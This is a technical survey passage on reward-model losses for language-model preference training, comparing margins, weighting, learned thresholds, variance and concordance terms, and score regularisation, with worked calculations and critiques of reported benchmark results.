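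Reward models exaggerate the differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, these differences accounted for 45 to 65% of the variance in each scorer's scores but only 26% of the variance in human ratings. To correct for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting only part of each prompt's average score. When they chose the fraction on one set of prompts for use on another, the best fraction was almost always zero. They also fitted a regression with separate weights for the prompt's average and for the response's distance from it. This changed the selected set's rating by between −0.011 and +0.018 points, too little to show a benefit.

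The loss appeared on other measures too. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. After the subtraction, the HelpSteer responses selected by two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, were rated 0.10 and 0.21 points lower, respectively. On a set of news summaries, five of the six reward models selected worse responses, and the sixth did about as well as before.

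Comparing prompts correctly matters more for this kind of selection than ordering responses within them. Using the human ratings to choose how many responses to take from each prompt, while keeping each reward model's own order within prompts, would improve the selected sets by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06 more. These gains are upper limits because they treat each human rating as noise-free.

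Training on ratings recovered part of this gain. In the experiment described earlier, the loss included the difference between each prompt's mean score and its mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a version with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts. Models trained with the correct means selected sets rated higher than those selected by the shuffled versions, by 0.11 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.12 points at 0.6 billion, so the benefit came from matching each prompt to its own mean rating and not just from fixing the level of the scores.

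Keeping a prompt's average makes most sense when some prompts really do have better responses than others. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variance in the reward models' scores. On data like that, nearly all of the variation between prompts in the models' scores is error, and subtracting the average might help. Selecting better-rated responses also doesn't guarantee a better policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on responses selected with and without the subtraction, and found no difference between the trained models.

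## Losses that push preferred and rejected responses apart

Developers can also try to widen score gaps during training, by changing the loss. The simplest change subtracts a margin m from the score gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m ).

Meta trained reward models for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023, with a loss that subtracts a margin m from the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. When m is 1, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of 0 without the margin. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart after the model ranks the responses correctly.

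### What a uniform margin does

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer response A to response B, and let D be A's score minus B's. Raters who prefer A contribute −log σ(D − m) to the loss, and raters who prefer B contribute −log σ(−D − m). The expected loss is

−p log σ(D − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−D − m).

Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives

p / (1 + e^(D − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 + e^(−D − m)),

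which we can rearrange to

(1 + e^(D − m)) / (1 + e^(−D − m)) = p / (1 − p).

When m is 0, the left side simplifies to e^D, so D is the log-odds of the preference, as before. When p is 0.8 and m is 1, the best gap rises from 1.39 to about 2.15. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.15 means a 90% preference, but the true figure is 80%.

| Share preferring A | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
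|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 7.58 |

The gap always has the right sign and still grows with p, so with unlimited data and a network that can fit every pair, a uniform margin never changes which of two directly compared responses scores higher. It only widens the gaps, which makes the implied probabilities overconfident. A developer who knows m can recover the true probabilities by putting D back into the formula. Dividing all gaps by one temperature would recover them only approximately, because a margin of 1 multiplies the gap for a 60% preference by 1.8 but the gap for a 99% preference by only 1.2.

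A large uniform margin also makes the score gaps more alike. Without a margin, a 99% preference gets a gap 11 times as large as a 60% preference, but with a margin of 3, the gap is only about 3 times as large. The scores are further apart, but clear wins are harder to tell from doubtful ones.

A margin can reverse the ranking of two responses that raters never compare directly, because stretching two gaps separately does not give the same total as stretching their sum. Suppose raters compare A with C, B with E, and E with C, and the first response in each pair is truly better by 2.80, 1.39 and 1.39 respectively. A is then slightly better than B, since A beats C by 2.80 and B beats C by 2.77. With a margin of 1, the gap between A and C becomes 3.75, while the other two become 2.15 each and add up to 4.31, so B scores higher than A.

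Any gain in ordering must come from how a finite model learns from limited data. As Roitman notes, the plain loss already concentrates on hard pairs, because each pair's weight in the gradient is 1 − σ(gap). A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.05, while a mislabelled pair that the model scores 3 the other way has a weight of 0.95, twenty times as much. With a margin of 3, the weights are 0.50 and nearly 1, so the model keeps learning from pairs it already gets right, and mislabelled pairs count for relatively less. This could make the model more robust or lead it to memorise irrelevant details of easy pairs.

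A uniform margin made little difference to accuracy when Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, 2025). A DPO-trained policy implies a reward for each response, based on how much more likely training has made that response. These implied rewards ordered 71.15% of test pairs correctly without a margin and 71.18% with a margin of 1.

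*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly better results for a reward model built on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. A margin of 1 raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 69.6% on pairs like those in training and from 64.5% to 66.1% on RewardBench, but lowered it from 70.3% to 69.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In another experiment, with 20% of the labels corrupted, a margin of 1 raised average accuracy on three test sets from 72.4% to 74.0%. The higher average fits the idea that a margin reduces the relative influence of mislabelled pairs, although accuracy fell on one of the three sets.

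### Focal, hinge and other losses

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss with seven alternatives. They trained Gemma-2-27B with each loss on about 80,000 pairs and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

Focal loss multiplies each pair's loss by (1 − σ(gap))^γ, which further reduces the influence of easy pairs. A variant with a penalty reduces a pair's influence only once the model favours the chosen response. Hinge loss is max(0, m − gap), so it stops widening the gap once the gap reaches m. Margin squared error is (gap − m)², which also penalises gaps larger than m. The tempered loss replaces the logarithm with a curve that caps the loss from any one pair. Another version divides the gap by a temperature T during training. Cross-entropy trains the model to score every chosen response above zero and every rejected response below zero, without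 using the gap.

The second column of the table is calculated from the formulas in the same way as for the margin, with γ = 2 for the focal losses. The other columns are RewardBench scores. "Chat Hard" is a category of difficult chat comparisons.

| Loss | Best gap when 80% prefer A | Average | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.39 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| With temperature | 1.39 × T | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 |
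| Focal | 0.52 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 |
| Focal with penalty | 1.06 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Hinge | m | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 |
| Tempered | no finite gap | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 |
| Margin squared error | 0.6 × m | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| Cross-entropy | depends on other pairs | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 |

Liu and colleagues chose these losses to increase the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but focal loss shrinks it when raters disagree. It rewards confident correct predictions so little that the best prediction stays close to even odds. Hinge loss is lowest at a gap of m whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer A, so it discards information about how strong the preference is. Under the tempered loss, even a 51% majority makes the optimal gap infinite.

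No alternative beat the plain loss. The differences near the top of the table are too small to rank the losses, because RewardBench has 2,985 pairs and sampling error alone is at least 0.4 points. Changing the data mattered as much as changing the loss. When the team removed most of the pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark, the plain model's score rose to 94.3.

Cross-entropy is the loss that clearly fails. It trains the reward model to separate good responses from bad ones at one fixed boundary across all prompts, but the chosen response to a hard prompt may be worse than the rejected response to an easy one.

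The comparison measures only pairwise accuracy, so it provides no evidence about calibration or about the best and worst responses. It also doesn't include the Llama 2 margin or any other margin that varies with the strength of the preference.

### Adding a margin or weighting a pair

Most pairs in reward-model data have a single label, and the plain loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. A margin based on how strongly raters said they preferred a response gives the model new information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one setting tried for Llama 2 used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for responses that raters called significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better.

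Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed using preference strength as a weight instead. They multiply the plain loss by 3, 2 or 1, which has the same effect as showing the model strong preferences more often. The two methods behave differently once the model has learned a pair. This table shows how strongly a "much better" pair affects training at each reward gap.

| Gap | Plain loss | Weight of 3 | Margin of 3 |
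|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Giving strong preferences more weight in the loss makes the model learn to rank those pairs correctly sooner, but the effect then fades. Adding a margin keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards until it is well above 3.

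If all the labels for a pair have the same weight, the best gap is still the log-odds of the preference. Weights distort the gap only when raters on one side have a stronger preference than raters on the other. Suppose 80% of raters find A much better, with a weight of 3, and 20% find B slightly better, with a weight of 1. The best gap is then log(0.8 × 3 / 0.2), or 2.48, which implies that 92% of raters prefer A.

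Papers sometimes confuse the two methods. For example, the "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 instead of using a margin.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared all three losses on 6,766 pairs with human strength labels, using Llama-3.1-70B. They trained one set of models from scratch and started another set from their regression model.

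| Loss | From scratch, all | From scratch, Chat Hard | From regression model, all | From regression model, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Weighting did best in both settings. The Chat Hard results are more interesting because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe that category as comparing good responses with great ones, which is close to telling responses apart at the top of the scale. However, the category has only a few hundred pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of about two points. As noted earlier, always choosing the shorter response gets 90% of these pairs right, so a model could improve here just by being less sensitive to length.

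Later developers adopted weighting because of this result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the same weighted loss, and *AdaJudge* (2026) combines focal loss with a weight based on the square root of the preference strength. Weighting did less well in a broader comparison, in which Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. It beat adding a margin in seven of the twelve cases and lost in five.

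### Learning thresholds for each level of strength

Someone has to choose the margins and weights by hand, and a margin never penalises a gap for being too large. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid both problems by learning where each level of preference strength begins.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones below zero. Gaps between −0.5 and 0.5 then correspond to "about equal", gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 to "slightly better", gaps from 1.5 to 3 to "better", and larger gaps to "much better". Raters are noisy, so the model gives every label some probability. At a gap of s, the probability of "slightly better" is

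σ(1.5 − s) − σ(0.5 − s).

The loss is the negative log probability of the rater's label. If a rater said "slightly better", the loss is 1.41 at a score gap of 1 and 4.97 at a gap of 6, so training pulls the two scores together when they are too far apart. Training fits the thresholds and the reward model at the same time. The team adds a penalty on large thresholds because scores and thresholds could otherwise grow together without limit, as scores can under the plain loss.

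Averaged over the three models and two datasets, the results in per cent were:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Learned thresholds had the best average on both benchmarks, but they beat all three alternatives in only seven of the twelve cases. Two other versions, which did not force the thresholds to be symmetric around zero, did no better on average than fixed margins. The benefit therefore seems to depend on details of the method. These tables also don't include a plain Bradley-Terry model for comparison.

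Besides pairwise accuracy, the study tests whether the gaps predict how strongly people prefer one response. On 448 test pairs, the model with learned thresholds predicted the exact preference level, on a scale from −3 to 3, for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. For comparison, the team fitted thresholds to the gaps of models already trained with the other losses. The best of these came within one level for 48.7% of pairs.

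Afsharrad and colleagues' baselines are too weak to support their conclusion that post-hoc fitting cannot recover what joint training learns. According to figures from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, about 22% of pairs in the same dataset have an overall preference of 0, and another 33% are one level away. Always answering "about equal" would therefore come within one level for about 55% of pairs, more than any of the post-hoc fits did. Properly fitted thresholds should do at least as well as a constant answer, so the fitting probably went wrong.

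The team also compared the symmetric model's errors on RewardBench with those of a plain Bradley-Terry model. The number of errors fell from 433 to 282, and the average gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the average gap is hard to interpret because the gap is in raw score units. Dividing all of a model's scores by 7 would reduce it by nearly as much without correcting any errors, and the penalty on thresholds encourages small scores. A fair comparison would divide each model's wrong gaps by the typical size of its gaps.

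### Comparing one preference with another

Raters may find it hard to put a number on how strong their preferences are, so Chittepu and colleagues ask them which of two preferences is stronger. If people prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer C to E, the loss uses the model's current reward gap between C and E as the margin for A and B. Training treats this margin as a constant because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scoring E above C.

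They tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. The first pairs preferences at random. Because the loss trains only on the stronger preference in each pair, it trains on strong preferences more often. The second compares every preference with two weaker ones, so the loss trains on all preferences equally often. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored each response, and the difference between two responses' scores served as the true strength of the preference. As before, the results are for rewards implied by DPO.

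| Method | Accuracy | Spearman with strength | Pearson with strength | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 75.5 |
| Margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 75.8 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 77.5 |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 77.1 |
| Comparisons, random | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 78.9 |
| Comparisons, equal | 80.0% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 76.7 |

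Strength information made reward gaps track preference strength more closely, while a uniform margin did not. Strength information hardly changed accuracy on similar test pairs, except that giving every preference equal representation raised accuracy by almost nine points. This gain did not come from knowing which preferences were stronger, because accuracy rose slightly further when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with random ones. The method became more accurate on close pairs but less accurate on clear ones, so it is a bad choice for separating excellent responses from poor ones.

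The gains also shrank with more realistic labels. GPT-4.1 compared random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences, and its labels matched the order implied by the score differences 75% of the time. In this test, accuracy was 63.0% with random comparisons, 62.8% with no margin and 64.0% with score differences as weights.

### Votes and response times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of preference strength that developers may already have, such as how many annotators agree or how quickly each one decides. Quick decisions often mean strong preferences, but some annotators make every decision quickly. *ResponseRank* therefore compares response times only within groups, such as the decisions of one annotator, and uses only their order.

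Developers rank the pairs in each group from strongest to weakest and put an imaginary pair with a gap of 0 at the bottom. The Plackett-Luce model then gives the probability of this ranking. If the stronger of two pairs has a gap of 2 and the weaker a gap of 1, the probability that the stronger pair comes first is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. The probability that the weaker pair then beats the imaginary one is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73. The product is 0.49, and the loss is its negative natural log, 0.72. If the reward model swapped the two gaps, the loss would be 1.53. A group with one pair gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix pairs with and without strength information.

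On simulated data, where the true utilities are known, the method needed 61 to 83% as many pairs to match the plain loss. Kaufmann and colleagues also measured how well the model learned preference strength, by correlating the absolute true and predicted differences across random pairs of items. This correlation ignores whether the predicted order is right. Multiplying all scores by the same factor does not change it, so it is higher when the predicted gaps are proportionate to the true ones, not when they are simply larger. Their method also did better than the plain loss on this measure.

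The evidence on real text is limited to accuracy. It comes from experiments, each repeated 30 times, on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of responses.

| Source of strength | Change on RewardBench 2 compared with plain loss |
|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | +3.0 points |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Response time | no benefit |

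Response times may have failed because annotators also had to explain their choices, which takes time however strong the preference. Annotator agreement worked best, reaching the plain loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement among four people is also direct evidence about p, the share who prefer a response, and soft labels could supply p more simply. The experiment compared *ResponseRank* only with a model trained on majority labels, so it doesn't show whether ranking the pairs has any advantage over soft labels.

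Random strength rankings also improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, but not on RewardBench 2. Part of the MultiPref improvement came from the altered training procedure, as with the random labels in the DPO experiment.

### Margins that the model sets for itself

The remaining methods need no human information about preference strength. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 grade the strength of preferences and used the grades as margins, which raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%. They then replaced the grades with the average reward gap in the current training batch, and applied this margin only to pairs whose gap was below that average. Accuracy rose for all five models on all six datasets, and the distribution of gaps widened. Most of the gains were small, averaging 0.4 points for the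 largest model, which was built on Llama-7B. Pairs with below-average gaps also include most of the mislabelled ones, so this margin increases the influence of wrong labels on training.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed *ChARM* for role-playing chatbots, where expert labels are scarce. They set the margin according to how much more likely the reward model is to write the chosen response than the rejected one, and they interpret a large difference as confidence that the label is right. A small additional loss keeps the model good at writing role-play.

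The table shows how often reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with human preferences about two qualities.

| Training | Consistency with character's knowledge | Attractiveness of character |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| With margin and writing loss | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| With extra machine-selected pairs too | 69.4% | 68.2% |

These are large gains, but the baseline was barely better than guessing, and it scored only 50.8% and 52.0% on characters absent from training. The paper's margin is a sum over the words of a response, so it tends to be larger when the rejected response is longer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from correcting a preference for long responses.

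APLOT takes the opposite view of which pairs need a large margin. Li and colleagues want the model to work hardest on pairs that look alike and that it can barely separate. In each batch, they compare every chosen response i with every rejected response j, including responses to other prompts, and calculate a cost

C_ij = γ S_ij + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(r_i − r_j)),

where S is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses and r is the score. With γ at 0.5, two responses with a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 have a cost of 0.68. Two with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 3 have a cost of 0.17.

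Optimal transport then matches the set of all chosen responses to the set of all rejected ones at the lowest total cost, and each response can be split among several partners. The margin for chosen response i is the sum of its matching costs, weighted by how much of i goes to each partner. A chosen response gets a large margin when it resembles most of the rejected responses in the batch, because even its lowest-cost matches then have a high cost.

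The size of these margins is unclear. If each chosen response has a weight of 1/N in a batch of N, as in the paper's formulas, the margin can't exceed 1/N, which is under 0.01 for a batch of 128. Margins that small would barely change the loss, so the code probably rescales them. Comparing scores across prompts is also questionable, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

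With the small Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, APLOT's accuracy was 73.8% on pairs like those in training, compared with 68.8% for the plain loss and 69.6% for a margin of 1. On RewardBench, it reached 74.1%, compared with 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for the margin of 1. Li and colleagues took the baseline results from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain.

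Llama-3.1-8B allows a closer comparison, since Liu and colleagues also started from it and used the plain loss. Trained on the Skywork data with APLOT, it scored lower than their model on RewardBench (92.1 against 92.5) but higher on RM-Bench (71.7 against 70.1). When Li and colleagues applied APLOT to the finished Skywork model, its RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 94.4, but that model also had more training.

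ChARM and APLOT both report gains, although one gives larger margins to pairs that are easy for the model and the other to pairs that are hard for it. Neither adds new evidence about how strongly people prefer one response over another. Their gains therefore more likely come from how a margin changes training than from margins that match human preferences.

None of these three studies measured calibration, but Li and colleagues did test how well reward models pick the best response. They used the models to choose from up to 405 responses to each of 300 prompts, then scored the choices with the larger Skywork model. The scores kept rising with the number of responses for APLOT but levelled off or fell for several other methods. However, the larger model was trained on the same collection of preferences as the models being tested, so it may share their mistakes about which responses are best.

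## Losses that shape the whole score distribution

A margin widens the gap in one pair at a time. A developer who wants wider scores overall could instead reward spread directly, by subtracting a multiple of the variance of all the scores in a training batch:

loss = average of −log σ(gap) − λ · Var(r).

The weight λ sets how much a given amount of variance lowers the loss. This loss breaks down in two ways.

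### How a variance bonus goes wrong

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². The Bradley-Terry loss on a wrongly ordered pair grows only about in proportion to c, so a variance bonus always outweighs it at a large enough scale. Suppose a batch holds one wrongly ordered pair and the bonus has weight λ = 0.1. The variance of two scores is a quarter of their squared gap, so the bonus is 0.025 times the squared gap and exceeds the loss once the gap passes about 40.

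| Gap in the wrong direction | Bradley-Terry loss | Variance bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.03 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 250 | −150 |

The total loss rises until the gap reaches about 20, then keeps falling as the gap grows. Beyond that point, training pushes the two responses' scores further apart in the wrong order. No finite set of scores minimises the loss, even when annotators disagree and the plain loss would have a finite optimum.

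A small weight λ on the bonus can hide the problem. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and λ is 0.05, the total loss has a local minimum at a gap of about 1.67, slightly above the plain loss's minimum at 1.39. Only when the gap passes about 8 does widening it further lower the total loss. Training might look normal until a few pairs pass that point.

The second failure is that the model can raise the variance of its scores without better separating responses to the same prompt. Suppose two prompts each have one response scored 1 and one scored 0, so the variance of the four scores is 0.25. Adding 10 to both scores for the first prompt raises the variance to 25.25. The gap within each prompt is still 1, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change.

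### Three repairs

Bounding the scores, for example with a curve that flattens at 1 and 5, gives the loss a minimum. But variance within fixed bounds is largest when the scores pile up at both ends. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 2, whereas 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have a variance of 3.2. A strong variance bonus therefore encourages the model to give the best and second-best responses the same score, even though a developer interested in the extremes wants to tell them apart.

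Computing the variance separately for each prompt removes the incentive to shift all of a prompt's scores together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines reward variance this way, over a policy's responses to one prompt, with scores between −1 and 1. However, most preference data have only two responses per prompt, so the bonus becomes λ/4 times the squared gap between their scores. This bonus widens the gap even when the rejected response scores higher.

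*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) combines these two repairs while keeping the order and average of the rewards the same. It adjusts the rewards for a group of responses after the reward model has computed them. This leaves the reward model's training unchanged, so the model gets no better at identifying which response is better.

A third repair replaces the bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between the standard deviation of the model's scores and that of human ratings, which is smallest when the two are equal. However, this penalty requires human ratings and uses only their standard deviation, so the model could reach the target by spreading out the wrong responses. A loss that compares each score with the human rating of the same response makes better use of the same data.

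### Training for concordance

The concordance correlation coefficient measures how close two sets of numbers come to being equal, not just to lying on a line. For model scores r and human ratings Y, it is

C = 2 Cov(r, Y) / ( Var(r) + Var(Y) + (mean of r − mean of Y)² ).

The concordance correlation coefficient, C, equals 1 only if every score equals its rating. For continuous scores, it is the same as quadratic weighted kappa. Developers can train a model on rated responses by minimising 1 − C in each batch.

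If the means agree, and the model's standard deviation is k times the human one, the formula simplifies to

C = 2ρk / (1 + k²),

where ρ is the correlation. For any fixed positive ρ, this is highest at k = 1, where the spreads match and C equals ρ. Squared error, as shown earlier, is lowest at k = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6 and human ratings that have a standard deviation of 1, the two measures behave as follows.

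| Model spread / human spread | Concordance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 1.67 | 0.53 | 1.78 |

A model that gives every response the mean human score can have the same squared error as one that spreads its scores 20% more widely than the human scores, but the first has a concordance of 0 and the second 0.59. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping*, derive the relation between the two measures and use it to explain why minimising squared error often fails to raise concordance.

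The gradient shows how the concordance loss widens scores. Changing a single score r_i changes C at a rate proportional to

(Y_i − mean of Y) − C · (r_i − mean of Y).

The loss stops moving a score only when the score is 1/C times as far from the mean rating as the human rating is. If the mean rating is 3 and C is 0.5, a response that people rated 5 has a target of 7 instead of the 5 it would have under squared error, and one that they rated 1 has a target of −1 instead of 1. The exaggerated targets offset the averaging that makes scores from ordinary regression too narrowly spread.

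Training for concordance doesn't change the best possible ordering. Concordance can't exceed the correlation, and no function of the model's input correlates better with the ratings than their conditional mean, which is also what minimizes squared error. Stretching that conditional mean to match the spread of the human ratings gives the highest possible concordance. With unlimited data and a flexible network, training for concordance would therefore give the same result as ordinary regression followed by mean-and-variance matching. Any improvement in ranking would have to come from how a finite network learns, perhaps because the loss pushes it harder to fit the extremes.

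Concordance losses are established in emotion recognition. *Aff-Wild Database and AffWildNet* (2019) describes a network that scores how positive and how active a person's emotion is, trained mainly on 1 − C with squared error alongside. One reason it gives is that higher concordance brings "smaller variation" in the predictions. When scores are compressed, however, concordance rises as their spread grows towards that of the human scores. The network also scores emotion rather than quality, and a model can have high concordance over the whole range yet order the best or worst items incorrectly. Direct evidence that this loss helps a quality scorer at the extremes is lacking.

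The loss also needs a batch large enough to estimate means and variances. It fixes the level of the scores across prompts, and preference pairs can't supply information about that level. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), which uses concordance to compare training runs, subtracts the means first, which removes the last term of the denominator. Subtracting the means within each prompt would leave the prompt's level free but require ratings of several responses per prompt.

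### Barriers that hold scores in

Some developers have worried more about scores that are too wide. InternLM2, a language model released in 2024, used a reward model with a penalty that confines scores to between −5 and 5. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the aim was to keep scores stable and consistent from one training run to the next. The penalty on a score x is

−( log(x + 5) + log(5 − x) ),

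multiplied by a weight and added to a focal ranking loss. Moving a score from 0 to 3 adds 0.45 to the penalty, moving it to 4 adds 1.02, and moving it to 4.9 adds 3.23. The penalty grows without limit as the score approaches 5.

The barrier gives the loss a finite optimum even when a model orders every training pair correctly. Suppose we add it to a plain Bradley-Terry loss with a weight of 0.01 per response. If everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the gap between the two scores then settles at about 5.7, with scores near 2.8 and −2.8, instead of growing forever. The barrier also discourages the model from adding a large constant to one prompt's scores. Its drawback is that separating responses at the extremes adds a large penalty, for example when an excellent response and a very good one both already score above 4.

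### Batch sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that plain Bradley-Terry training spreads scores in a harmful way. They call the problem over-optimisation, meaning that a reward model keeps improving on data like its training set but not on unfamiliar prompts or responses. This is different from optimising a policy too far against a reward model.

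Their argument starts from the last layer, which multiplies the network's hidden state h, a long list of numbers, by a list of weights w. The score is

r = |w| · |h| · cos ψ,

where the bars denote length and ψ is the angle between the two lists. The length of w starts near 1, and it was still near 1 after training. The network therefore has to widen gaps by changing its hidden states. As training went on, the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved further apart, and the distances became more uneven. Hong and colleagues think that this unevenness makes scores unreliable on new data, much as overly large outputs make ordinary classifiers overconfident.

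The paper's remedy adds λ times the squared average of all scores in the batch, but this formula doesn't match the paper's explanation. Scores of 100 and −100 average zero, so they would incur no penalty. This penalty's gradient pushes every score in a batch by the same amount, which corrects their average but not their spread. The gradient formula in the paper instead pushes each score towards zero in proportion to its size, as a penalty on the average squared score would. It is unclear which version produced the results.

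To test the method, the team trained models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which 17 language models wrote the responses. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the preferences, so these tests measure agreement with ArmoRM, not with people. The tests varied whether the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, or both were new.

Hong and colleagues compared their method with the plain loss, the hinge loss described earlier and two others. One, normalised loss, divides the gap between the two scores by their combined size. The other adds two terms to the plain loss that push the score of every chosen response above zero and the score of every rejected response below it. The table shows their results averaged over four reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The first column is pairwise accuracy, and the others are Kendall's tau over four responses per prompt.

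| Loss | Nothing new | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.8% | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| Hinge | 83.6% | 0.667 | 0.569 | 0.562 |
| Normalised | 81.0% | 0.622 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Extra push from zero | 82.9% | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.539 |
| Sum-to-zero | 84.0% | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.580 |

Sum-to-zero regularisation did best in every column, but the gains were small. If there are no ties, a rise in tau from 0.565 to 0.580 means the model orders 79.0% of pairs correctly instead of 78.2%. The gains were larger in the 3-billion-parameter models than in the smaller ones.

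The extra push away from zero is a spread-encouraging loss, and it lowered rank agreement in all four tests. Hong and colleagues predicted this, because the push should make the hidden states even more uneven. But it also imposes the same boundary between good and bad responses on every prompt, as the failed cross-entropy loss in the Skywork comparison did, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of spread. Normalised loss failed because it can't reflect how strong a preference is. The normalised gap can't exceed 1.41, and scores of 0.01 and −0.01 already reach that maximum.

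The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Skywork's preference data and tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the incorrect answer does in hard pairs, and the styles match in normal pairs.

| Weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
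| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

With regularisation, accuracy rose on the hard pairs, where style misleads, fell where style helps, and fell slightly where style is equal, leaving the total unchanged. This pattern fits a weaker preference for elaborate style better than it fits Hong and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the regularised model notices subtler differences. The unregularised model was Skywork's published one, which Hong and colleagues did not train themselves, but the model with the smallest regularisation weight scored almost the same.

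They also measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the hidden states occupy. For the plain model, it rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench, which they interpret as overfitting. With regularisation, it was 33.5 on the training data and 33.6 on RM-Bench.

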